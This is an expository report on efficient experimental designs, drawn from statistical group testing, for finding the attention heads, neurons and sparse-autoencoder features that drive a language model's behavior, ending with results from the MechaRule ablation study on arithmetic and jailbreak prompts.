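# Efficient experimental designs for finding the components that drive a neural network's behavior

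## What is being searched for, and why is testing components one at a time too slow?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of this work begins with a search for the parts of a language model that produce a particular behavior, such as choosing the right verb form or refusing a request. The direct method is to disable one part, run the model again and see whether the behavior changes. A component is any part that an experimenter can disable separately. It is load-bearing if removing it, alone or together with others, changes the behavior by more than a threshold set in advance.

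Testing one component is simple, but a network has so many that testing them one at a time is too slow. Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models existed, when they screened blood samples for a rare disease or looked for the few factory settings that affect a product, and they developed designs that test many candidates at once. How well those designs work on a neural network depends on what a test of a component measures and on how the effects of several components combine.

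### Heads, neurons and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a running total of the components' outputs. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. Its basic units are neurons, each of which outputs a single number.

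Models have far fewer attention heads than neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use to test their methods, has 144 heads. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, lists 93 layers and 96 heads, which makes 8,928 if every layer has the full number. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the November successor, K3.1 Pro, also has 93 layers. Kimi K3 divides the MLP in 92 of its layers into 896 "experts" with 3,072 neurons each, for a total of about 253 million neurons. Each token uses only 16 experts per layer, but together these contain about 4.5 million neurons.

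Researchers also construct components of their own. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations (the numbers that its parts output as it runs). The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum:

x = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + error

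Here b is a constant, each v is a direction that ideally represents a single concept, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. To ablate one feature, an experimenter changes its strength and leaves the rest of the sum, including the error, unchanged. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats features as parts of the model in this way.

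Published dictionaries are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides up to 256,000 features at each of three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, or nearly 50 million for the 62-layer model. It also provides dictionaries of a million features at four chosen layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers all 64 layers of one model with about 80,000 features per layer, or some 5 million in total. None of these dictionaries is complete. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the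 variance in the activations, which left up to 35 percent in an error term that a search among features cannot reach.

### A test on one prompt pair

Marks and colleagues illustrate the basic test with two inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers". After the first, a competent model prefers "is" to "are". Let the score m be log P(is) − log P(are), the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to the two words. Activation patching then takes three forward passes (runs of the model on one input), which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call clean, corrupt and patched:

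1. Run the model on "The teacher" and record the score.
2. Run it on "The teachers" and store the activation of every component.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again. When the computation reaches component c, overwrite its activation with the stored one, let everything downstream recompute, and record the new score.

The effect of the component is the drop in the score:

effect of c = m(clean run) − m(run with c overwritten)

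Suppose the clean score is 3.0, which makes "is" about twenty times as likely as "are", and overwriting one head lowers it to 1.2, or about three times as likely. The head's effect is the difference, 1.8. (Marks and colleagues reverse both subtractions, which gives the same number.) Some components lower the score, so overwriting them raises it and their effect is negative. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, rank components by the absolute value of their effects because they want to know how much each one matters in either direction.

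Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from "The teachers" and restoring a single component from "The teacher". Makou and colleagues describe this version as a test of sufficiency, while overwriting tests necessity.

Patching is one kind of ablation, and the kinds differ in what they replace a component's activation with. Zero ablation uses zeros. It needs no second prompt, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) objects that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A value the component never normally produces may also push the model outside its normal range, which can lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the behavior. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its activation from another prompt, either a random one or one that differs in a single respect, as "The teachers"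 does.

Replacing a component's output with a mean or resampled value deletes only the information that varies across the prompts, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers an advantage. Suppose a component signals that a verb comes next, after both "The teacher" and "The teachers". Patching in its value from the other prompt changes nothing, whereas zeroing it might ruin the output. The component is irrelevant to the choice between "is" and "are" but may be essential for producing a verb at all, so the choice of replacement determines which of these roles the experiment tests.

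Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many insertions. If a component's activation is +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later part of the model squares it, resampling always gives 4, the same as the normal run, and shows no effect. Mean ablation inserts 0, whose square is 0, and shows a large effect. The kind of ablation is therefore part of the definition of what a search is looking for, and it can change which components the search returns.

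### The cost of testing everything

Every component can use the same clean and corrupt runs, so testing N components on one prompt pair takes N + 2 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues treat the same neuron at each token position as a separate node, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022. Testing all of them on one prompt pair would take about ten months at a hundred passes a second, which is a generous rate for a model of that size.

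One pair is rarely enough, since an effect may depend on some quirk of the word "teacher". Even if we ablate each feature at all token positions at once to save work, testing a dictionary of one million features on 64 pairs takes 1,000,000 × 64 = 64 million forward passes, or a little over a week at the same hundred passes a second. The results cover only one behavior and one kind of ablation. Testing a different behavior requires different prompts and another 64 million passes.

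Sparse features reduce the number of tests, because zero ablation doesn't change a feature that is already at zero. With 300 active features per token, a 20-token prompt activates at most 6,000 of the million features, so 64 such prompts need at most 384,000 passes. Patching must also test features that are active only on the second prompt, which at most doubles the figure. Wider searches still need many passes. The wider setting of *Qwen-Scope* keeps 100 features active per token in each of 64 layers, which gives up to 128,000 candidates for a 20-token prompt and about 8 million passes for 64 prompts. Longer prompts need more passes because they activate more of the dictionary. Gradient methods estimate every component's effect from a few passes, so they need even less compute, but they are less reliable.

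### Effects of sets

The tests described so far ablate one component at a time, but a test can ablate any combination. Let S be a set of components and let f(S) be the model's score, averaged over the prompts, after ablating every member of S. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines essentially this function for a single input. The intact model's score is f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and the effect of ablating S is f(∅) − f(S). A mask lists the components a test ablates. Evaluating one mask takes one forward pass per prompt, whether it ablates a single component or half the model, and all the designs that try to beat the exhaustive sweep rely on this.

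N components have 2^N possible subsets, and testing components one at a time covers only N + 1 of them. The rest are too many to measure, since even 20 components have 1,048,576 subsets. Any conclusion about untested sets therefore needs an assumption about the shape of f. The most convenient assumption is additivity, which means that the effect of a set equals the sum of its members' separate effects. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious reason to expect additivity in a network full of nonlinear steps, but they adopt it as an approximation to test.

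The invented scores below for two components, A and B, show what additivity leaves out. In the backup pair, B contributes little while A is intact but replaces most of A's contribution once A is removed.

| Ablated set S | f(S), additive pair | f(S), backup pair |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 |

In the additive pair, removing A costs 3, removing B costs 2 and removing both costs 5. In the backup pair the separate costs are 1 and 0, and yet removing both again costs 5. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain:

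interaction of A and B = [f(∅) − f({A, B})] − [f(∅) − f({A})] − [f(∅) − f({B})]

It comes to 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 for the additive pair and 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 for the backup pair.

The main effect of a component is the change from ablating it, averaged over the states of the other components that the design includes, so it depends partly on the design. Suppose a design runs all four rows. In the backup pair, removing A lowers the score by 1 when B is intact (10 to 9) and by 5 when B is already gone (10 to 5), so A's main effect is 3. For B the two drops are 0 and 4, so its main effect is 2. The additive pair has the same main effects. A design that removes only one component at a time leaves out the last row, and the main effects it measures for the backup pair are 1 and 0. With a threshold of 1.5, an experimenter using that design would select both members of the additive pair and neither member of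 the backup pair.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint effect of any set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. Three components, for example, have three pairwise terms and one three-way term. Backups also occur in real networks. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". Some of the attention heads involved show a substantial effect only after researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, researchers found these backup heads by trying combinations, guided by a prior guess about what the heads were doing.

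### Few components matter, and missing one is costly

If only 20 features in a million matter, and each has a detectable effect when ablated alone, 999,980 of the single-feature tests will find nothing. Every shortcut relies on this sparsity. If ablating a thousand features together leaves the score unchanged, that one run could replace a thousand separate ones, as long as no effects within the group cancel or back each other up. If half of all components mattered, a group of a thousand would contain about five hundred that matter, and we would learn almost nothing about any one of them from the run.

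There is decent evidence that some behaviors are sparse in this sense. Marks and colleagues looked for small sets of nodes that preserve most of a model's performance on subject-verb agreement when everything else is mean-ablated. They needed about 100 nodes in the very small Pythia-70M and about 500 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. With neurons in place of features, they needed around 1,500 and 50,000 to preserve half the performance. This comparison somewhat favors features, because some of the nodes are autoencoder error terms, each of which combines everything the dictionary failed to capture. The comparison also depends on where neurons are measured. Marks and colleagues used the outputs of the MLP block, while Arora and colleagues used the activations inside it. With a better scoring method as well, Arora and colleagues preserved nearly all of the behavior in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons.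 That model has roughly 459,000 neurons at every token position.

A larger share of components seems to be involved when the components are coarse, such as attention heads. The published circuit for the name-completion task, meaning the set of heads said to carry it out, contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 percent. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow skill, and broader behaviors may well depend on many more components. Even if a small set is sufficient by itself, there may be important components outside it, because testing the set alone would not reveal a backup elsewhere.

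A shortcut can report a component that does not matter or miss one that does, and a miss is much harder to correct. Suppose a shortcut returns 220 features, of which 20 are genuine and 200 are false alarms. Ablating each of the 220 separately on 64 prompt pairs takes 14,080 passes, about 0.02 percent of the full sweep, and removes the false alarms. If the shortcut returns only 19 of the 20 genuine features, checking the list will not reveal the missing one. It is somewhere among the nearly one million features that the shortcut excluded, and, as Kramár and colleagues observe, going through those requires the computation that the shortcut was meant to avoid. A sensible design therefore tolerates many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Ablating features separately can also remove genuine ones. With a threshold of 1.5, it would reject both A and B, the backup pair in the table. A component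 flagged by a joint test therefore also needs a check with its partner disabled.

To compare designs by the number of forward passes they need, this report uses a single running example with one million features, 64 prompt pairs and 20 unknown features that drive the behavior. One million matches the size of the smallest Claude dictionary and the widest in Gemma Scope 2, and the example tests every feature rather than skipping inactive ones. Twenty is a round assumption on the low side of the counts above, which are higher partly because they treat the same unit at different token positions as separate nodes. In the simplest version, the 20 effects add up and the other 999,980 features do nothing; harder versions include backups and effects that cancel. Testing each feature separately on every prompt pair takes 64 million forward passes, which is the baseline for the other designs.

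## How few tests could find the components that matter?

One forward pass can ablate any number of features, so an experimenter can save work by ablating many together and examining the group further only if the score changes. Statisticians call this group testing. They developed it for blood samples, and their theory includes a lower limit on the number of tests any scheme needs.

### Pooled blood samples

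During the Second World War, the United States tested every drafted man for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing several men's blood and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man separately. This works because the test reacts even to very diluted blood, so one infected sample makes the whole pool positive.

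With groups of g people and an infection rate p, the expected number of tests per person is

1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g

The first term is each person's share of the pooled test. The rest is the probability that the pool contains at least one infected member, in which case everyone in it needs a second test. At an infection rate of 1 percent, Dorfman found that groups of 11 save 80 percent of the tests. At a rate of 30 percent, the best group size saves only 1 percent.

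The method needs a yes-or-no result, so we count a group of features as positive if ablating all of it changes the score, averaged over the 64 prompt pairs, by more than the threshold. The survey *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019; second edition 2026) gives the best group size for Dorfman's scheme as √(N/k), where N is the number of candidates and k is the number that matter. If 20 features in a million matter, this is about 224. The first stage then tests 4,465 groups, at most 20 of which are positive, and testing their members takes up to 20 × 224 = 4,480 more tests. The total is about 8,900 tests instead of a million.

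Group testing reduces the number of tests much less for attention heads. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small contains 18 percent of the model's heads. At that rate, Dorfman's formula gives groups of three and about 113 tests, instead of the 144 needed to test each head separately.

### The counting bound

A simple counting argument shows how much further any scheme could go. T tests with yes-or-no results can produce at most 2^T different patterns of results. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k features out of N, and a scheme that always finds the right set needs a different pattern for each of them. So 2^T must be at least C(N, k), which means

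T ≥ log₂ C(N, k)

If exactly one of eight features matters, there are eight possible answers, so finding it takes at least three yes-or-no tests. If 20 features in a million matter, there are about 2^337.6 possible sets, so the minimum is 338 tests. This bound applies to both adaptive and non-adaptive designs, and allowing some risk of error barely lowers it. Aldridge and colleagues give 2^T / C(N, k) as the maximum probability of finding the k features that matter among N with T tests. With 328 tests in the million-feature example, that probability is only about 0.1 percent.

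The bound also explains why testing features one at a time is inefficient. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit only if both results are equally likely. A test of one random feature is positive one time in 50,000 and provides about 0.0003 bits on average. Dorfman's groups of 224 are positive 0.4 percent of the time and provide about 0.04 bits. Getting close to 338 tests requires groups whose results are much harder to predict.

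### Splitting groups in half

Sobel and Groll (1959), in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample*, introduced the idea behind the most economical adaptive designs, which is to split a positive group repeatedly. The experimenter tests half of the group. If that half is positive, the search continues inside it. If it is negative, something in the other half must matter, and the search moves there without testing that half as a whole. Here is the search through eight features when only feature 6 matters:

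| Test | Features ablated | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | positive | at least one of the eight matters |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | negative | 1 to 4 do not matter, so one of 5 to 8 does |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | positive | 5 or 6 matters |
| 4 | 5 | negative | 5 does not matter, so 6 does |
| 5 | 7 and 8 | negative | nothing else matters |

The fifth test is necessary because the earlier tests did not rule out features 7 and 8. If feature 7 also mattered, test 5 would be positive, and separate tests of 7 and 8 would bring the total to seven. Splitting therefore saves almost no tests when a quarter of the features matter.

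Starting by ablating all million features would waste a test, since the result is almost certain to be positive. Hwang's version of binary splitting, which Aldridge and colleagues describe, starts with groups that contain about one load-bearing feature each. If 20 features are load-bearing, that means 20 groups of 50,000, which take 20 tests. Each load-bearing feature then takes at most 16 halvings to isolate, plus one test to see whether its group contains another, so the total is at most 20 + 20 × 17 = 360. Hwang also used group sizes that are powers of two, which always split evenly. With 31 groups of up to 32,768 features, each load-bearing feature needs 15 halvings and one further test, so the total is at most 31 + 20 × 16 = 351, only 4 percent above the counting bound.

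### Choosing all the groups in advance

In binary splitting, the experimenter has to wait for each result before choosing the next group. With a non-adaptive design, an experimenter with enough hardware can run all the tests at once. The simplest way to read the results is COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit). The experimenter puts each feature into each group with probability p, runs the tests, rules out every feature that was in a negative group, and takes the remaining features as the answer.

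A given test rules out an irrelevant feature if the group includes that feature and none of the k load-bearing ones, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. This is highest at p = 1/(k + 1), or 1/21 in our example, which makes groups of about 47,600 features. Each test then has a 1.795 percent chance of ruling out any particular irrelevant feature, and the expected number left after T tests is about

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.01795)^T

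Finding the k components that matter among N takes roughly e × k × ln N tests, where e is about 2.718. For 20 components among a million, that is about 750 tests, which leave an average of 1.3 false alarms (components wrongly flagged as mattering). To have a 99 percent chance of no false alarms, the experimenter needs about 1,020 tests.

If every result is correct, COMP never misses a load-bearing feature, because such a feature cannot be in a negative group. Its only errors are false alarms, and each takes one test to check, so stopping the group tests early can reduce the total. After 540 group tests, about 57 false alarms remain alongside the 20 load-bearing features, and testing all 77 separately brings the total to about 617. A related procedure, DD (definite defectives), looks for positive groups in which COMP has ruled out every member but one. The remaining member must be load-bearing.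 DD reports only these features, so it has no false alarms, but it can miss load-bearing features. Since misses are much harder to correct, COMP is the safer choice for a first screen.

| Scheme | Tests | Forward passes on 64 pairs | Rounds of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 1,000,000 | 64,000,000 | 1 |
| Dorfman, groups of 224 | 8,945 | 572,480 | 2 |
| COMP | 750 | 48,000 | 1 |
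| COMP, then single tests | about 617 | about 39,500 | 2 |
| Binary splitting | at most 351 | 22,464 | 17 or more |
| Counting bound | 338 | 21,632 | |

At a hundred passes a second, binary splitting would take less than four minutes, while testing every feature separately would take more than a week.

A better non-adaptive design puts every feature into the same number of groups, about 20, which reduces COMP's total from 750 to about 575. Ravi and Shomorony (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Non-Adaptive Group Testing With Markovian Correlation*, note that procedures that judge each item separately need about 1.44 times the theoretical minimum, which would be about 490 tests here. They also prove that fewer tests are enough when the items that matter come in runs, with about a fifth as many needed if the average run is five items long. But a feature dictionary has no natural order, so using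 this result would require some prior reason to expect certain features to matter together.

Procedures that consider all the features jointly can do even better. Aldridge and colleagues report that non-adaptive designs can match the counting bound for very large problems in which so few items matter, and that one such design has a reasonably fast decoder. As far as they know, nobody has tried it at practical sizes.

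All these designs also depend on k, which the experimenter does not know. Suppose the experimenter chooses the group size for 20 important features, but 40 matter. COMP would then need about 2,040 tests, compared with about 1,500 for groups of the right size. This increase is tolerable, and the experimenter can detect the error because too many groups test positive.

### When some results are wrong

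The standard model of noise assumes that each result is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others. A test then provides at most 1 − h(ρ) bits, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

If 10 percent of results are wrong, h is 0.469 and each test provides at most 0.531 bits. The minimum number of tests then rises from 338 to about 636, a factor of 1/0.531, or about 1.9. The factor is 1.09 when 1 percent of results are wrong and 5.3 when 25 percent are.

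Noise does more damage to COMP than these factors suggest. Each load-bearing feature is in about 36 of the 750 groups, and a single false negative among them rules it out. If 10 percent of results are wrong, a load-bearing feature has only a 2 or 3 percent chance of not being ruled out. A more tolerant version of COMP uses the share of a feature's groups that test positive. In this example, that share would be about 90 percent for a load-bearing feature and 60 percent for an irrelevant one, so a cutoff between the two can separate them, given enough tests.

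Errors in tests of a language model are unlikely to be independent. Rerunning the same mask on the same prompts gives essentially the same score, so repetition does not average out the error. The experimenter needs new prompts or different groups to reduce it. Errors are also more likely when a group's effect is close to the threshold.

In *Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing*, Hellsten, Hvarfner and colleagues (2025) look for the few inputs that affect a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. They change a group of inputs, measure how far the output moves, and compare the movement with two bell curves centered on zero instead of a fixed threshold. The narrow curve describes groups with no important inputs, where the output moves only because of noise, and the wide curve describes groups with at least one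 important input. To estimate the widths, they divide the inputs into bins and change one bin at a time. If they assume that at most ten inputs matter, they use the ten largest movements to estimate the wide curve and the rest to estimate the narrow one. An important group can also produce a small movement, so one small movement makes it less likely that the group matters but doesn't rule it out. This method seems to suit model scores better than COMP, which permanently discards a feature after one negative result.

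### Tests that return a size

Reducing a score to yes or no discards information. In quantitative group testing, each test instead returns the number of load-bearing items in the group. With 20 load-bearing features, a test has 21 possible results (0 to 20), so by the counting argument 21^T must be at least C(N, k). This lowers the minimum from 338 yes-or-no tests to 77 quantitative ones.

Non-adaptive designs need about twice as many tests. The count in a large random group is usually close to its average, so most of the 21 possible results are rare and a typical test provides only about half the possible information. For large problems, the best non-adaptive design needs about (2k / log k) × log(N/k) tests, or roughly 144 here.

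An adaptive design could in principle halve this, but *Learning to Ask* (Soleymani and Javidi, 2025) reports that no earlier algorithm had beaten the non-adaptive figure. The paper's method counts the load-bearing items in each of several groups and then splits every group in half. It only has to find the count for each left half, because subtraction gives the count for the right. A small transformer trained for this chooses which left halves to test together. With eight load-bearing items, the method needed an average of 4.30 tests per round of splitting, compared with 5.05 for the best earlier method and a theoretical minimum of 2.52.

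Effects on a model's score are not whole numbers, though. A drop of 3 may come from one strong feature or three weak ones. The problem in Arnold's *Generalized Group Testing Procedures* (1977) is a closer match, because each item has an unknown value and a test returns the sum of the values in a group. The search begins with the sum of all the items and may stop there if every item seems safe based on that sum.

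Dorfman had already considered something similar for batches of a chemical. A pool of g equal samples has the average of their impurities. To catch every batch with impurity above a limit L, it is enough to retest each pool whose average exceeds L/g. This works because impurity cannot be negative, so the other batches cannot pull the average down to L/g or below. The same rule can fail for features, because ablating one may lower the score while ablating another raises it, and the two effects can cancel in the sum.

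### Cancellation and backups

The totals for yes-or-no tests all assume that a group is positive exactly when it contains a load-bearing feature, so adding features to a positive group can never make it negative (a form of monotonicity). The invented scores below break this assumption in opposite ways. The threshold is a change of 1.5, and the backup pair is the same as before.

| Features ablated | Score, cancelling pair | Score, backup pair |
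|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| A | 8 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 5 |

In the cancelling pair, A and B, ablating either feature alone changes the score by 2, but ablating both has no effect. If a group contains A, B and no other load-bearing feature, the test is negative and COMP rules out both. Suppose the pair is among the 20 features in our example and the other 18 all lower the score. The chance that at least one of COMP's 750 groups contains A and B but none of the other 18 is about 51 percent. Smaller groups are much safer because A and B are less likely to be tested together. In Dorfman's scheme, with random groups of 224, they have only about a 1 in 4,500 chance of sharing a group.

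Backups cause the reverse problem, because only a group that contains both features is positive. If the backup pair is among the 20, about 14 of COMP's 750 groups contain A but neither B nor any other load-bearing feature. These groups are all negative, and any one of them is enough to rule out A. B is ruled out in the same way. Dorfman's scheme also misses the pair, even if both features are in the same group. That group would be positive, but A and B would then test negative individually, because ablating either one alone changes the score by no more than 1.

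Binary splitting can even select a feature that does nothing. Suppose that features 3 and 6 in the group of eight are the backup pair, with 3 as A and 6 as B, and that the other six are irrelevant. Ablating all eight gives a positive result. Ablating 1–4 lowers the score by only 1, which counts as a negative result, so the search moves to 5–8. Ablating 5 and 6 also gives a negative result, so the search moves to 7 and 8. Ablating 7 gives another negative result, so the procedure selects feature 8 without having tested it on its own. A separate test of feature 8 would reveal the mistake but would not identify 3 and 6.

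Statisticians have studied both problems. Aldridge and colleagues describe a model with "inhibitors", which make a test negative even if the group contains items that matter, much as one half of a cancelling pair cancels the other's effect. In another model, complex group testing, certain sets of items give a positive result only when the whole set is in the group, as backups do. These models need their own designs, and the totals in the earlier table do not apply to them.

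### How large should a group be?

A yes-or-no test is most informative when the group has a 50 percent chance of testing positive. A random group of g features contains none of the 20 load-bearing ones with probability (1 − g/N)^20, which equals one half when g is about 34,000. That is 3.4 percent of the dictionary, and removing that many features at once may stop the model from behaving normally.

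For sparse features, the disturbance is smaller than you would expect from the number, because such a group would contain only about ten of the roughly 300 features active on a token in the Claude dictionaries. Neurons are a harder case, since most of them have nonzero output on every token.

Even so, small effects can add up. Over a 20-token prompt, a random group of 34,000 features could contain about 200 active ones. If ablating each of these lowered the score by just 0.0075, the total drop would be 1.5, enough to reach the threshold even if the group contained no load-bearing features. If that happened in most groups, nearly every test would be positive and the results would provide almost no information.

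Smaller groups reduce this risk but require more tests, and how many more depends heavily on the design. The table's COMP column gives the number of tests that leaves about one false alarm.

| Group size | Chance of a positive result | Information per test (bits) | Binary splitting, at most | COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 percent | 0.05 | 4,087 | 54,200 |
| 1,024 | 2 percent | 0.14 | 1,197 | 13,800 |
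| 4,096 | 8 percent | 0.40 | 505 | 3,650 |
| 32,768 | 49 percent | 1.00 | 351 | 810 |

Reducing the starting groups from 32,768 to 4,096 features adds only 154 tests to binary splitting. Each group would then contain about one of the features active on a given token, so testing it seems unlikely to disrupt the model much. Smaller groups add far more tests to COMP, because it has to place each irrelevant feature in about 14 negative groups on average to be reasonably sure of ruling them all out. If only small groups can be tested without disrupting the model too much, there is a strong case for an adaptive design. Small groups also make it less likely that a cancelling pair goes unnoticed, but they are worse for finding backups. Two features that back each other up have only a 0.4 percent chance of being in the same random group of 4,096, so a search that starts from groups of that size will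 almost always miss them.

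## Does testing components in groups work in a real language model?

The savings calculated so far assume that a group tests positive exactly when it contains a component that matters. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, tried adaptive group testing on three language models. In some runs they also ablated every candidate separately, which revealed what the group tests had missed. Their system, MechaRule, found nearly all the components with a large effect using a small fraction of the usual testing. It did much worse with weak components, and worse still when the goal was to find ablations that correct a model's mistakes.

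### How the search works

MechaRule looks for components that determine whether a model succeeds at a task. The arithmetic prompts are problems such as "127 + 58 =" with numbers up to 299. The models are Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B, which solve 71.8 and 55.2 percent of the problems, and the older GPT-J-6B, which solves only 2 percent.

The components are MLP output coordinates. For each token, the MLP block in each layer of Qwen2-1.5B adds a list of 1,536 numbers to the residual stream, and each place in the list is one coordinate. Sovrano and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but each one combines the outputs of all 8,960 neurons inside the block. To ablate a coordinate, they replace it with its average value over 256 prompts, but only while the model generates its answer, so the model processes the prompt normally.

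Each search covers one direction of change. To find coordinates that correct answers depend on, it uses only problems that the intact model solves and counts how many answers become wrong. A separate search starts from wrong answers and counts how many become right. In both cases, a rule learned from the model's successes and failures, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", divides the prompts into two sets of up to 64. The search then goes through the model one layer at a time:

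1. Make a shortlist of coordinates with EAP-IG, a gradient method.
2. Ablate all the shortlisted coordinates in the layer together and record the share of answers that flip in each prompt set.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on each share and take the larger bound.
4. If it is below 0.2, discard the whole group.
5. Otherwise, split the group in two and repeat steps 2 to 4 on both halves. When a group is down to one coordinate, keep it if its bound is at least 0.2.

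The bound allows for the small number of prompts. If x of n answers flip, it is the value of p that solves

P(at most x flips in n prompts, if each flips with probability p) = 0.025

If a group flips the answers to 6 of 64 prompts, the observed share is 9 percent and the bound is 0.193, so the search discards the group. A seventh flip raises the bound to 0.21, and the search continues. A coordinate can therefore survive even if it flips only 11 percent of the sampled answers. This lenient rule suits a first screen, where a miss is worse than a false positive.

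For each surviving coordinate, MechaRule tries to learn a second rule that predicts which answers will flip when that coordinate is ablated. This step depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When Sovrano and colleagues scrambled the success labels before learning the first rule, the number of coordinates with a second rule fell from 1,486 to 242 across all their arithmetic and jailbreak runs.

### Overtopping

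Let a strong coordinate be one that flips at least 20 percent of the answers in either prompt set when ablated alone. The search can find it only if every group that contains it, from the whole layer down, also tests positive. Sovrano and colleagues give the name overtopping to the pattern that makes this likely, in which one or a few strong members account for most of a group's effect and remain detectable inside it. Their clearest example is a group of 475 coordinates in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, tested on problems that the intact model solves:

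| Coordinates ablated | Accuracy, first prompt set | Accuracy, second prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| all 475 | 1 percent | 0 percent |
| one half (237) | 84 percent | 81 percent |
| the other half (238) | 0 percent | 1 percent |
| one coordinate from the half of 238 | 3 percent | 0 percent |
| one coordinate from the half of 237 | 93 percent | 85 percent |
| another from the half of 237 | 98 percent | 89 percent |

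A single coordinate does almost as much damage as all 475. Adding up the coordinates' separate effects would be misleading, since the group can't flip more than 100 percent of the answers and one coordinate already does that. The two weaker coordinates in the last rows show up only after the split separates them from the dominant one. Their bounds are 0.25 and 0.21, so the search keeps both.

Ablating different strong coordinates can also flip many of the same answers. In a group of 860 coordinates in layer 26, ablating two members separately flips 46 and 57 percent of the answers on one prompt set, yet ablating the whole group flips only 61 percent. This overlap violates additivity but doesn't interfere with a yes-or-no search. Sovrano and colleagues describe an idealized model in which a group flips an answer whenever at least one of its members would flip it alone. In that model, adding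 coordinates to a group never reduces its effect, so the search can lose a strong coordinate only through sampling error.

If groups without a strong coordinate also reliably test negative, the number of tests needed to find k strong coordinates among N grows in proportion to k log(N/k) + k, as in binary splitting. False positives make the search longer but don't cause it to miss strong coordinates.

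### Comparison with testing every coordinate

Exhaustive ablation took so much computation that Sovrano and colleagues completed it for only one rule per combination of task, model and direction. The arithmetic results are below. Each fraction shows how many of the strong coordinates found by exhaustive ablation MechaRule also found. The last three columns group these coordinates by the share of answers that each one flips when ablated alone.

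| Model and direction | Cost, share of exhaustive | All strong coordinates | 20–30 percent | 30–50 percent | 50 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, right to wrong | 1.96 percent | 120/160 | 51/87 | 21/25 | 48/48 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, right to wrong | 2.63 percent | 38/38 | 14/14 | 7/7 | 17/17 |
| GPT-J, right to wrong | 4.06 percent | 298/398 | 168/263 | 106/111 | 24/24 |
| Qwen2-7B, wrong to right | 1.46 percent | 11/168 | 6/117 | 4/48 | 1/3 |
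| Qwen2-1.5B, wrong to right | 0.42 percent | 3/23 | 3/20 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| GPT-J, wrong to right | 0.41 percent | 10/16 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 7/8 |

Sovrano and colleagues ran the same comparison on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model, and MechaRule found 311 of 395 strong coordinates. Over both tasks, it found 791 of 1,198, or 66 percent, using an average of 2.14 percent of the computation needed for an exhaustive search. It found 129 of the 133 coordinates that flip at least half the answers.

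In its best run, MechaRule found all 38 strong coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B with 2.63 percent of the work of an exhaustive search. If the exhaustive search takes one test for each of the 43,008 coordinates, that is about 1,130 group tests, or about 2.6 times the theoretical minimum of 436 given by the counting bound. Some of the excess is avoidable, because MechaRule tests both halves of every positive group, while Hwang's procedure often infers the result for one half from the other.

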